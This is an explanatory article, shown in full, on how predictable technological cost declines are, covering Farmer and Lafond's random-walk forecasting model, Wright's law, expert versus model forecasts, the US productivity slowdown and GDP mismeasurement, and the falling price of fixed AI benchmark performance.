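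Twenty years later, the same method would have overestimated progress instead. At the average rate of 1985–2005, computing would have become about 860 times cheaper by 2015, but Coyle and Hampton's estimates for CPUs imply only about an eightfold gain. Part of that gap comes from comparing chips with whole computers, but the two series are close enough before 2005 that most of it must reflect a real slowdown.

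Using the entire record wouldn't have solved the problem. The average log rate from 1850 to 2006 is 0.19, which is lower than in any decade after 1945 and far higher than the rate before 1945. A forecaster in 1945 with almost a century of data would have made a worse error than most. Extrapolating growth of 3% a year, they would have predicted that a dollar would buy about a third more computing by 1955, but it bought 91 times as much.

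## How much do improvement rates differ between technologies, and how well do they predict?

Computing alone has too few decades of data to show how well long-run improvement rates predict future progress. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) addresses this by pooling yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer. It tests more than 6,000 forecasts on the 53 that had clearly become cheaper.

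### The spread of rates

The median log rate of the 53 technologies is 0.07, so a typical one became about 7% cheaper each year and took ten years to halve in cost. The table shows some of the fastest and slowest. Volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost.

| | Log rate | Annual factor | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 2.32x | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 1.79x | 0.32 |
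| Transistors | 0.50 | 1.65x | 0.24 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 0.45 | 1.57x | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 1.43x | 0.29 |
| Polyester fibre | 0.12 | 1.13x | 0.10 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 1.11x | 0.15 |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 0.04 | 1.04x | 0.05 |
| Milk (US) | 0.02 | 1.02x | 0.02 |
| Nuclear electricity | −0.13 | 0.88x | 0.22 |

The rates fall into two groups. Forty-eight technologies have log rates of 0.12 or less, while a faster group of five, DNA sequencing and four kinds of electronic hardware, have rates of 0.36 or more. The mean log rate of 0.11 is a bad baseline because it is higher than the rates of 47 of the 53 technologies but less than a third of the slowest rate in the fast group. A forecaster has to decide which group a new technology resembles before the distribution is much help.

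Some things have hardly improved. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Farmer and Lafond also mention work on more than a hundred minerals, none of which changed in price by as much as a factor of ten over a century. Solar modules, by comparison, became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013.

### Biases in the sample

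Farmer and Lafond chose technologies mainly because data were available. Of their 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Those series therefore end just before the first oil crisis, which made the raw materials for many chemicals more expensive.

Most of the data come from a collection at the Santa Fe Institute. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), who used the same collection in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, warn that it is not representative because it was assembled from published studies of falling costs. Researchers are more likely to study a product's costs if those costs fell, so the collection probably overstates the typical rate of improvement.

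The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped, which include nuclear electricity, crude oil and cane sugar, had no statistically significant improvement. Putting them back lowers the median log rate only from 0.07 to 0.06. But the omission matters more for someone forecasting a new technology, who can't know whether it will improve like solar modules or stagnate like nuclear electricity.

The data for television sets, by contrast, must understate the rate of improvement, because they give the cost of a set without adjusting for the large improvements in quality.

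Christopher Magee and his collaborators measured performance as well as cost, but their data also cover a limited share of technologies. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) count reliable measurements for just over 30 technological domains, which together account for less than 15% of US patents. Calculating a domain's improvement rate directly requires a long record of performance measurements. Patents exist for almost every domain, so researchers in the group use patent data to estimate the missing rates. This greatly widens coverage, but it assumes that the relationship between patents and progress in the measured domains also holds in the rest.

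### Cost as a random walk

The simplest way to project a constant rate is to draw a straight line through past log costs and extend it. This method treats any departure from the line as temporary. If a shortage pushes this year's price above the line, the forecast for next year is still on the line.

Farmer and Lafond instead start every forecast from the latest price. In their model, log cost is a random walk with drift, meaning that it falls by a fixed average amount each year plus or minus a random shock, and the effect of each shock is permanent:

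y(t) = y(t−1) − g + n(t)

Here y(t) is the log cost in year t, g is the technology's true log rate, and n(t) is that year's shock, with mean zero and standard deviation K. The model is the general form of Moore's law with random shocks added. On average it forecast more accurately than the straight line, especially over short periods.

The forecaster does not know g and has to estimate it from the average fall over the past m years. If ĝ is the estimate, the forecast for τ years ahead is y(t) − ĝτ, and the error is:

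actual − forecast = τ(ĝ − g) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The two parts of the error have different causes. The first comes from misjudging the trend. Each yearly change has a variance of K², so the average of m of them has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m. The second part comes from future shocks, and because these are independent, their variances add up to K²τ. The first part depends only on past shocks and the second only on future ones, so the total is:

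variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose a technology's log cost has fallen by 0.10 a year over 30 years, with a volatility of 0.15, about the same as for solar modules. The central forecast for ten years ahead is exp(−1), or 37% of today's cost. The forecast variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/30), or 0.30, so the standard deviation is 0.55. A 95% band extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, which is 1.07 in logs, or a factor of about 2.9. The band therefore runs from 13% to 108% of today's cost.

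So even after 30 years of steady progress, the technology still has a small chance of being more expensive a decade from now. Three quarters of the variance in this example comes from future shocks, which more past data would not reduce. With five years of data, most of the variance would come from uncertainty about the trend, and the band would widen to a factor of five either way.

The formula assumes K is known, but in practice the forecaster also has to estimate it, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This raises the error by 7% with 30 years of data and doubles it with five.

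### Correlated shocks

Real shocks are not independent. A year of unusually fast progress tends to come before another, perhaps partly because many of the data points are averages over a year, and averaging makes the changes in even a pure random walk look correlated. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over to the next year:

n(t) = v(t) + θv(t−1)

The v terms are independent, and θ is the share of last year's v that carries over. Errors now accumulate faster, because a surprise in one year is followed by a smaller one in the same direction. In the formula for the variance, (τ + τ²/m) becomes:

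[−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 for all technologies. In the example above, this widens the 95% band from a factor of 2.9 to about 4.2, so the range becomes 9% to 156% of today's cost. The chance that the technology will cost more in ten years than now rises from about 3% to 9%.

The full model, applied to solar modules with data up to 2013, gives a median forecast that the price will fall from 82 cents per watt in 2013 to about 15 cents in 2030. It gives a roughly 5% probability that modules will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

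### Testing the model on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates using only the data available at each date. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the rate from the previous five yearly changes, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecasts with actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

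The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but with independent shocks, the model predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. With θ at 0.63, it matched them well at nearly every horizon, although Farmer and Lafond chose that value to produce the best match. When they instead averaged the values of θ estimated for individual technologies, they got about 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. The value of 0.63 may therefore be making up for something missing from the model, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified. Still, one adjustable number had to fit 20 horizons, so the match is decent evidence that the bands are about the right width.

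Costs tended to fall slightly less than predicted in the longer forecasts. This bias was statistically significant only for forecasts of more than 11 years, which cover fewer technologies.

Forecast errors kept shrinking as Farmer and Lafond extended the estimation period from four years to 16, about as much as expected if each technology improves at a stable rate. The result was similar for periods of up to 35 years, but only five technologies had records that long. For most technologies, the best baseline is therefore the average rate over the whole available record rather than over the latest few years.

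These tests are somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond selected the 53 technologies because their costs fell over the whole period, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. They got similar results when they repeated the tests on random halves of the sample, but those halves also contained only technologies that had improved.

The fastest-improving technologies are also the hardest to predict. Across the sample, volatility is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the log rate, so a technology with a log rate of 0.5 has about seven times the volatility of one with a log rate of 0.05. Farmer and Lafond had no reason to expect this relationship, but they suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

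DNA sequencing shows how this affects a forecast. Its log rate was 0.84 a year in their data, which run from 2001 to about 2013. Epoch AI's log rate for 2001 to 2025 is 0.61. If the two series are comparable, the rate after 2013 was only about 0.38. Projecting the earlier trend would have implied that sequencing would become about 24,000 times cheaper over the next 12 years, but it became roughly 100 times cheaper. This large error falls well inside the model's 95% band, which extends by a factor of about 2,900 in each direction even with independent shocks. The band represented the uncertainty fairly, but it is so wide that it is almost useless for planning.

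### Wright's law

Moore's law relates cost to time, while Wright's law relates it to experience, with cost falling by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright studied how manufacturers got better at making a fixed design, not improvements from new designs. Later researchers applied his relationship much more broadly.

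In logs, Wright's law is a straight line:

log cost = constant − w × log cumulative production

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(−w). For solar modules w is 0.38, so each doubling reduces the cost by 23%.

If cumulative production grows at a constant log rate r, log cost falls by g = w × r every year, which is Moore's law. Devendra Sahal pointed out this equivalence in 1979. As long as production grows exponentially, cost falls along the same path whether experience or time is responsible, so the cost data can't show which it is.

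The table checks the equivalence with the estimates of Lafond and colleagues, who studied 51 technologies. Their rates differ slightly from those in the first table because some of their series cover different years.

| | Cost fall per doubling | Log growth of cumulative production | w × r | Actual log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 44% | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 38% | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
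| Solar modules | 23% | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Laser diodes | 17% | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Wind turbines | 5% | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Milk | 83% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The match is worst for laser diodes and wind turbines, whose cumulative production grew unusually erratically. Researchers need such fluctuations to tell the laws apart. If Wright's law is right, costs should fall faster when cumulative production grows faster, and more slowly when that growth slows.

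Growth in cumulative production rarely fluctuates much, because one good or bad year barely changes the running total. For the plastic PVC, the standard deviation was 0.136 for growth in annual production but only 0.024 for growth in cumulative production.

The figure for milk looks absurd because production grew very slowly. Cumulative production would take about a century to double, so a small yearly fall in cost adds up to a large fall per doubling. The estimate also depends on how much milk farmers had produced before the data began. Lafond and colleagues had to infer this amount from the later growth rate, and slower growth leads to a larger estimate of it.

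Moore's law and Wright's law made very similar errors in hindcasts. When one predicted too large a fall in cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest horizons, but there were few forecasts at those horizons, and Lafond and colleagues gave it the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have. An earlier comparison by Nagy and colleagues (2013), using similar data but a straight-line model, found that the two laws performed about equally well, and better than the alternatives.

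For a forecast that assumes business as usual, Moore's law is just as good as Wright's law and needs less information. The choice between them matters when someone plans to change how much is produced. If experience causes costs to fall, a government can make a technology cheaper by subsidising its use. If costs fall with time regardless, the subsidy only buys more of the technology while it is still expensive.

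There is evidence against a purely causal reading of Wright's law. Lower prices increase demand, so falling costs can increase production as well as the reverse. Lafond and colleagues cite Funk and Magee, who found significant improvements in technologies with little accumulated production. They also cite a 2016 study by Magee and colleagues, who used patents to measure experience and found that costs fell exponentially even where patenting did not grow exponentially.

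A forecaster using Wright's law must also decide what counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, compares several defensible choices, such as whether producers learn from every variant of a technology around the world or only from some. These choices lead to materially different forecasts, even when the percentage fall in cost per doubling of experience is the same.

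### Models against experts

The usual alternative to a statistical model is to ask experts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both on six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared actual costs in 2019 with forecasts that experts had made in various earlier years and with forecasts for the same years from four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws.

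The models' median forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. The actual cost was also much more likely to fall within the models' 90% range than within the experts'.

Experts' ranges are often too narrow to contain the actual value, according to several reviews cited in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021). Experts seem to have learned little from this, since Meng and colleagues found that experts' ranges for 2030 are also generally narrower than the models'.

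Both experts and models underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Wind power is one example of how fast costs fell in those years. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that the cost of onshore wind energy fell by 35–46% per doubling over five years, two to four times the long-term rate. Most of the experts the lab had surveyed in 2015 did not expect this.

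Meng and colleagues' results do not show that historical rates are generally too pessimistic. Farmer and Lafond's longer forecasts, which covered far more technologies and periods, were too optimistic. Meng and colleagues tested six technologies from a single sector over at most ten years, and anything that helped several of them at once, such as strong policy support, would have made many forecasts wrong in the same direction. Experts have also been too optimistic at times. For several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

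Experts may be more useful if forecasters ask them about a technology's characteristics. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2024), Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much customers needed them customised. They used the answers to identify similar technologies, then took a rate from the historical record of those technologies. For solar, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. This method could work for technologies too new to have a record of their own.

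### S-curves

A common objection to extrapolating any exponential trend is that growth eventually slows, so the full curve is S-shaped. This is clearly true of how widely people use a technology, because use can't grow forever. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, studied the spread of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their S-curves had very similar shapes.

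A forecaster may know that a curve will flatten without knowing when. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) found that standard methods tend to put the ceiling too low, and that this bias can persist even after 30% of the curve is visible. A method that draws on all 120 technologies does better, with central forecasts typically within a factor of two even when it starts from only 5% of eventual use. The uncertainty for an individual technology can still be large. For example, the 90% range for solar generation in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16.

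Cost has no such obvious limit on improvement, but under Wright's law it would also fall more slowly once production levelled off. Wright's law and Moore's law therefore give very different forecasts for a mature technology, even though they are interchangeable while it is expanding. At the historical growth rate of solar modules, cumulative production equals about 2.7 years of current output. If annual output stayed constant from now on, Wright's law predicts that modules would become 44% cheaper over the next ten years but only 20% cheaper over the ten years after that, while Moore's law predicts a 70% fall in each decade.

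Physical limits can also restrict how far costs fall. Fuel accounts for about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, and its price has no downward trend. Typical coal plants turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. Farmer and Lafond call doubling that efficiency a spectacular improvement, but it would only halve the fuel cost. The cost of solar modules halves in about seven and a half years.

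In the hindcasts, the shortfall at long horizons is consistent with some technologies levelling off, but it is small, so levelling off does not seem to have been a major source of error over periods of up to 20 years. Over longer periods, a new technology can also replace one that has stalled, as compact fluorescent lamps replaced incandescent bulbs. A forecast of the price of light would have been wrong to assume that the limits of incandescent bulbs applied to all lighting.

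### Sudden jumps

The opposite objection is that progress sometimes jumps far ahead of its trend. Several of Farmer and Lafond's series contain clear breaks, which they did not model separately. These breaks contributed to the hindcast errors, but the errors still fitted the model. They also found little evidence that extreme shocks were more common than a normal distribution implies. In simulations, such shocks mostly increased the errors of short-range forecasts. The real errors one and two years ahead were also somewhat larger than predicted, but only by about as much as chance could explain.

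This is good evidence that moderate breaks don't ruin forecasts, but weak evidence about rare, very large ones. The 53 series contain only about 1,000 yearly observations in total, and most cover 20 years or less. A jump that happens once in 1,000 years of data might appear once in the sample or not at all.

The start of electronic computing in the 1940s was a jump of this kind. A forecaster in 1945 who extrapolated growth of 3% a year would have missed it even with the random-walk model. With a century of data, correlated shocks and the volatility that Farmer and Lafond's relationship gives for 3% growth, the ten-year forecast would have had a standard deviation of about 0.2 in logs. The actual 91-fold gain was more than 20 standard deviations above the forecast. Pre-war progress was probably more uneven than this assumes, but no plausible volatility would have put the gain within the 95%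 band. Farmer and Lafond recognise that progress in computing accelerated over the long run, and suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of about 50 years or less.

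## Why has economy-wide productivity grown so much more slowly?

An economy's productivity is usually measured by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), TFP in American private business outside farming grew by 0.9% a year between 1987 and 2025. At that pace, it would take about 77 years to double. Computing has improved about fifty times as fast, with the price of computing power halving about every year and a half since 1945.

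Statisticians can't observe TFP directly. They take the growth of output, subtract the growth of inputs and call the remainder TFP growth:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth + labour's share × labour growth)

The Bureau combines capital and labour growth by weighting each by its share of total cost. In 2025, capital grew by 2.7% and labour by 1.1%, giving input growth of 1.7%. Output grew by 2.6%, so TFP grew by 0.8%, which differs from the 0.9% gap between the output and input figures because of rounding.

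The remainder, TFP, includes more than technology. Reed College's course page *Information Technology and Productivity* points out that TFP also rises when firms gain from operating on a larger scale, or when surplus farm workers move to more useful jobs in cities.

### The American record

The longest records are for output per hour of work, which is easier to measure. Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, estimates that it grew 1.50% a year in 1890–1920, 2.82% in 1920–70 and 1.62% in 1970–2014. Education and additional capital contributed about the same amount in each period. The difference came from TFP, which grew almost three times as fast in 1920–70 as in the other two periods. Gordon attributes the faster growth to a cluster of late nineteenth-century inventions, mainly electricity and the internal combustion engine.

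The table compares three sets of TFP estimates. Gordon's come from an article that the blog Daily Quiddity (2016) reproduced. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) uses a series developed by the economist John Fernald, which also removes changes in how intensively firms use their workers and machines.

| | Period | TFP growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Quiddity (Gordon's estimates) | 1920–70 | 1.9% |
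| | 1970–94 | 0.6% |
| | 1994–2004 | 1.0% |
| | 2004–14 | 0.4% |
| Li (Fernald's series) | 1996–2004 | 2% |
| | 2005–22 | 0.5% |
| | 2023 to mid-2026 | 0.7% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1990–2000 | 0.9% |
| | 2000–07 | 1.3% |
| | 2007–19 | 0.6% |
| | 2019–25 | 1.0% |

The three series differ by a factor of two in their estimates for the years around 2000, so it is safer to compare periods within one series than across series. But growth slowed in the mid-2000s in all three.

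Other rich countries had a similar slowdown after 1973. Angus Maddison's estimates, reproduced by Reed College, cover six of them, including the United States. TFP in these countries grew by 0.7–2.1% a year in 1950–73 and by 0.1–0.7% a year in 1973–87.

The later revival was mostly American. *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon, 2018) reports that US growth in output per hour rose from 1.5% a year in 1970–96 to 2.4% in 1996–2006. Over the same periods, it fell from 2.7% to 1.5% in Western Europe and from 3.5% to 2.5% in the developed economies of East Asia. Firms in all these places could buy the same rapidly improving computers, so cheaper computing can't have been enough to produce a boom. Gordon says the reasons for the difference are not well understood.

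### Small sectors count for little

A sector's contribution to TFP growth is roughly its share of output multiplied by its own productivity growth. For example, a sector that produces 1% of output and whose productivity rises by 50% a year adds half a percentage point to the growth of the whole economy. Service industries produce about 80% of American output, according to work by Gregory Clark that Gordon cites, so they could add as much by improving just over 0.6% a year.

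Information technology has been an example of this. According to a Cato Institute volume on the growth slowdown, the industries that produce it made up only 2.5% of American output over the whole postwar period, yet they account for most TFP growth since the 1970s. Dale Jorgenson's estimates for 1995–99 attribute 0.50 of the 0.75 percentage points of annual TFP growth to information technology. If the sector's share was 2.5% in those years too, its productivity was growing by about 20% a year, while the other 97.5% of the economy contributed 0.25 points.

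The Cato Institute volume names the offshoring of much hardware production since 2000 as a significant cause of the later TFP slowdown. American firms could still buy better hardware, but productivity gains in foreign factories count in other countries' statistics.

Firms that buy better computers may not show much TFP growth either. Statisticians count a faster computer as more capital, so if an insurer's staff process more claims with new machines, output per hour rises but TFP may not. Li finds that American output per hour grew by 2.5% a year between early 2023 and mid-2026. More capital and more intensive use of workers and equipment together contributed 1.3 percentage points of that, and TFP growth contributed only 0.7.

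### What happens to the share as the price falls

The half-point contribution in the example lasts only as long as the sector keeps its 1% share of spending. If productivity grows 50% a year and customers receive the full gain through lower prices, the sector's prices fall by a third each year, and its share then depends on how much more of its output people buy. The table shows the result after ten years, assuming spending on everything else stays the same.

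| Growth in quantity bought each year | Sector's share after ten years | Contribution to TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.05 points |
| 50% | 1% | 0.5 points |
| 100% | 15% | 7.6 points |

In the first row, the technology improves as fast as ever but adds almost nothing to the growth figures, because people spend so little on it.

The economist William Baumol explained why an economy's average productivity growth can move towards that of its slowest industries. When productivity rises in some industries, wages there rise too, and schools and hospitals have to pay more to keep their staff, even if a teacher teaches no more pupils than before. Teaching therefore becomes more expensive relative to other things. If people still want about as much of it, it takes up a larger share of their spending, and its slow productivity growth counts for more in the average. Gordon names education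 and health care as important American examples. The price of higher education rose by 7.1% a year between 1975 and 2015, compared with 3.4% for consumer spending as a whole, although Baumol's effect may not explain all of the difference.

AI hardware is currently much closer to the last row of the table than to the first. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates American investment in computing equipment at roughly $400 billion a year, nearly triple its 2023 level, even though the price of a given amount of computing has been falling. Baumol's effect would start to limit AI's contribution only if people stopped increasing their spending on AI.

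### Slow adoption

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inventions like the light bulb from inventions like the dynamo, which generates electricity. The light bulb made workplaces more productive as it spread, but the direct gains stopped once nearly everyone had it. If an invention like this raises output per hour by 10% over the 20 years it takes to spread, it adds about half a percentage point to annual growth during those years and nothing afterwards.

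The dynamo had longer-lasting effects because it led to further inventions. Earlier factories used belts to carry power from a steam engine to their machines. Replacing the belts with wires and electric motors usually saved energy, and it also let owners arrange their factories differently, which brought a further gain. Baily and colleagues take this account from a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David.

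Redesigning factories takes time. Household electricity was already getting cheaper in the 1890s, but Gordon's fast period for productivity starts in 1920. Productivity was also slow to respond to computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The price of computing fell fastest between 1985 and 1995, but productivity growth picked up only at the end of that period.

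This argument can be used to excuse any disappointing technology, because a boom that hasn't arrived might still come. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) offers a partial test, using a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy is in a period of high productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the probability is 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on TFP. With data only up to 1997, the model's estimates were also inconclusive, although a boom had already begun, and the probability based on output per hour was again higher.

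That makes a delayed AI boom plausible, but there is little direct evidence of one so far. Li finds that only one of the four sectors with the highest AI adoption, professional services, now contributes more to productivity growth than before the pandemic. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) shows that TFP, adjusted for how intensively firms use their resources, fell by 0.4% in the year to mid-2026, though a single year of this series is very noisy.

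### Growth that the statistics miss

Errors in measuring quality can't explain most of the gap between productivity growth in the whole economy and in computing. Real output growth is the growth in spending minus the growth in prices, so if a price index misses one point a year of quality improvement, measured output growth is one point too low. The Boskin Commission estimated that the US consumer price index overstated inflation by 0.6 points a year because it missed new products and quality improvements. Correcting for an error of that size across all output would raise American TFP growth from 0.9% to 1.5% a year. That would make a big difference to living standards over a lifetime, but it is still only a thirtieth of the rate for computing.

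These errors can explain the slowdown only if they have grown. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) finds that labour productivity growth fell by 1.9 percentage points, from 3.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2004–15. *GDP a digital remix*, from the research team at the bank ING, gives one of the larger estimates of missed growth. It claims that official data understate American growth by 0.75 points a year, with 0.5 points coming from the digital economy and the rest from uncounted investment in things like brands and training. Businesses produce about 77% of GDP, so if all the missing growth were theirs, it would add about one point to their output growth. That would account for about half the slowdown, but only if statisticians had missed none of this growth before 2004.

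Gordon argues that official statistics missed more in the past than they do now. The United States had no consumer price index for cars before 1936, and hedonic indices for computers came much later. GDP also left out most of the value of running water, indoor bathrooms and the fall in infant mortality from 22% in 1890 to below 1% after 1950. Gordon cites estimates by Nicholas Crafts that counting longer lives roughly triples growth in output per person in the first half of the twentieth century.

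GDP was never meant to include longer lives, so leaving them out is weaker evidence of mismeasurement than errors in car prices. But price errors could explain the slowdown only if they had grown over time, and it is hard to see why they would have grown enough. Fernald found that the slowdown was in industries that make information technology or use it heavily. He interprets this as the end of an exceptional boom, although worsening measurement of digital products could produce a similar pattern.

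AI could make the measurement problem much larger. Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) quotes estimates by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025 and that its quality-adjusted output was growing by roughly 2,600% a year. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains that GDP already includes spending on AI, so the dispute is about whether it also captures the efficiency gains.

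The sector is about 0.8% of a $30 trillion economy, but growth of 2,600% is a factor of 27, or a log rate of 3.3. Multiplying the sector's share by that log rate gives 2.7 percentage points a year, more than the whole economy's growth of 2.1% in the year to mid-2026. It seems unlikely that this much growth is missing from the statistics. The estimate counts more efficient chips and algorithms as more output, but a customer whose AI model runs 27 times as efficiently does not necessarily get 27 times as much useful work from it. Still, a small share of the economy limits AI's contribution much less than it limited the contribution of computers.

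### Missing exports from chip designers

GDP equals domestic spending plus exports minus imports, so a data centre full of imported chips adds little to it. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI investment added about 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports and 0.14 after.

Epoch AI argues that the subtraction is too large, because much of the value of the imported chips is American. In its example, Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. An American data centre then buys the chip, now inside a server, for $50,000.

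| | Correct accounts | Actual accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic spending | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Contribution to GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

Nvidia's $30,000 should count as an American export. Customs records miss it because the chip is already abroad when Nvidia sells it, and records of intellectual property exports miss it because nobody pays Nvidia separately for the design. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, told Epoch AI that customs documents and other sources lack the necessary information.

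Epoch AI estimates that official figures have recently understated annual GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points, using Nvidia's American operating profit as a proxy for the missing value. If Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially, the gap would reach almost two percentage points by the end of 2028. A measure that adds up incomes instead of spending captures these profits, but it has other, larger errors.

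The 0.3 points are a substantial correction to current growth, but they explain little of the long slowdown, because Nvidia's profits only started rising sharply in 2023. They also measure profit, which can rise because chips are scarce as well as because they are better. Adding that profit to GDP would raise measured TFP even if part of the increase had nothing to do with technology.

### Which baseline to use

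A forecast of what a fixed AI task will cost in five years should start from the rates at which earlier technologies improved. TFP growth of 1% a year is no reason to expect that cost to fall slowly, since computing improved many times faster in the same economy.

Forecasting output requires a different baseline from forecasting AI capability. The closest precedent is the computing boom, which lasted about a decade. TFP growth during the boom was about half a percentage point higher than in the preceding period by Gordon's estimates, and 1.5 points higher than in the following period by Fernald's. To predict a technology's effect on output from its rate of improvement, a forecaster also has to estimate how much people will spend on it and how quickly firms will reorganise around it. Faster TFP growth would not necessarily mean that AI was improving, because firms could be learning to use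 the models they already had.

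## How fast has the price of a fixed level of AI performance fallen?

Most recent estimates are that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of between 5 and 30 a year. To hold performance constant, researchers choose a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it.

### The threshold price

The threshold price is the lowest price at which any available model reaches the chosen score. In the invented example below, the chosen score is 70% and one new model comes out each quarter.

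| | New model's score | New model's cost per question | Threshold price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 40 cents | 40 cents |
| After 3 months | 60% | 5 cents | 40 cents |
| After 6 months | 72% | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| After 9 months | 85% | 100 cents | 20 cents |
| After 12 months | 74% | 4 cents | 4 cents |

The 5-cent model scores too low and the 100-cent model costs too much, so neither affects the threshold price. That price falls 10x from start to finish. Researchers usually fit a straight line to the log prices so that the result doesn't depend only on the two end points. The line falls by 0.53 a quarter, which means the price falls 41% a quarter, or 8.3x a year.

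A matched-model index would show no fall here, because no model's own price changed. The threshold price captures the improvement but ignores performance above the threshold. It also isn't what the average customer pays, since many people prefer a better model to the cheapest adequate one.

A score that no model has reached has no threshold price. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests models on difficult work in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. The best model scores 12%, so the price of scoring 50% is undefined. If a model first reaches 50% next year, the threshold price series will start at a high price and omit the progress that made that score possible.

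### Price per token

The first studies used the price per token, because developers publish it. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that a million tokens cost $60 with OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020 and $0.10 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The price fell 600-fold, or 3.9x a year, but this compares a weak model with a much stronger one. GPT-4, a fairer starting point, cost $30 per million tokens when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and Gemini 2.0 Flash beats it on most benchmarks. The price of GPT-4's performance therefore fell at least 300-fold in 23 months, or about 20x a year.

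In 2025, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI measured how fast the price per token fell for models that matched or beat the scores of well-known models, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell 40x a year. Depending on the benchmark and the score to be matched, the rate ranged from 9x to 900x a year.

That range is less extreme in log rates, from 2.2 to 6.8, but still very wide. At 900x a year, a price halves every 37 days. The fastest falls all happened in the most recent year of data, so Cottier and colleagues doubted whether they would last.

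### Why price per token stopped being enough

Once reasoning models began to write long answers, a new model could charge less per token and still cost more to use.

Anthropic cut one of Claude Fable 5.1's token prices, the charge for storing text that the model will read again, by 75%. But Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that the average task in a standard set of tests cost $3.69 with Fable 5.1, up from $3.14 with its predecessor, Fable 5. The extra cost of Fable 5.1's reasoning and answers outweighed the discount.

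The length of an answer also depends on how much reasoning the user requests. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes language models controlling robots. More reasoning raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5.5 by 14.6 percentage points and added about $0.90 to the cost of each attempt. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which already succeeded at most tasks, more reasoning added only 2.3 points and cost $1.30. The same model can therefore have several scores at different prices.

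Later studies therefore measure the price per question or per task.

Gundlach and colleagues did this with data from Epoch AI and from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. They found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5–10 a year. This is near the bottom of Cottier and colleagues' range, as one would expect if newer models use more tokens.

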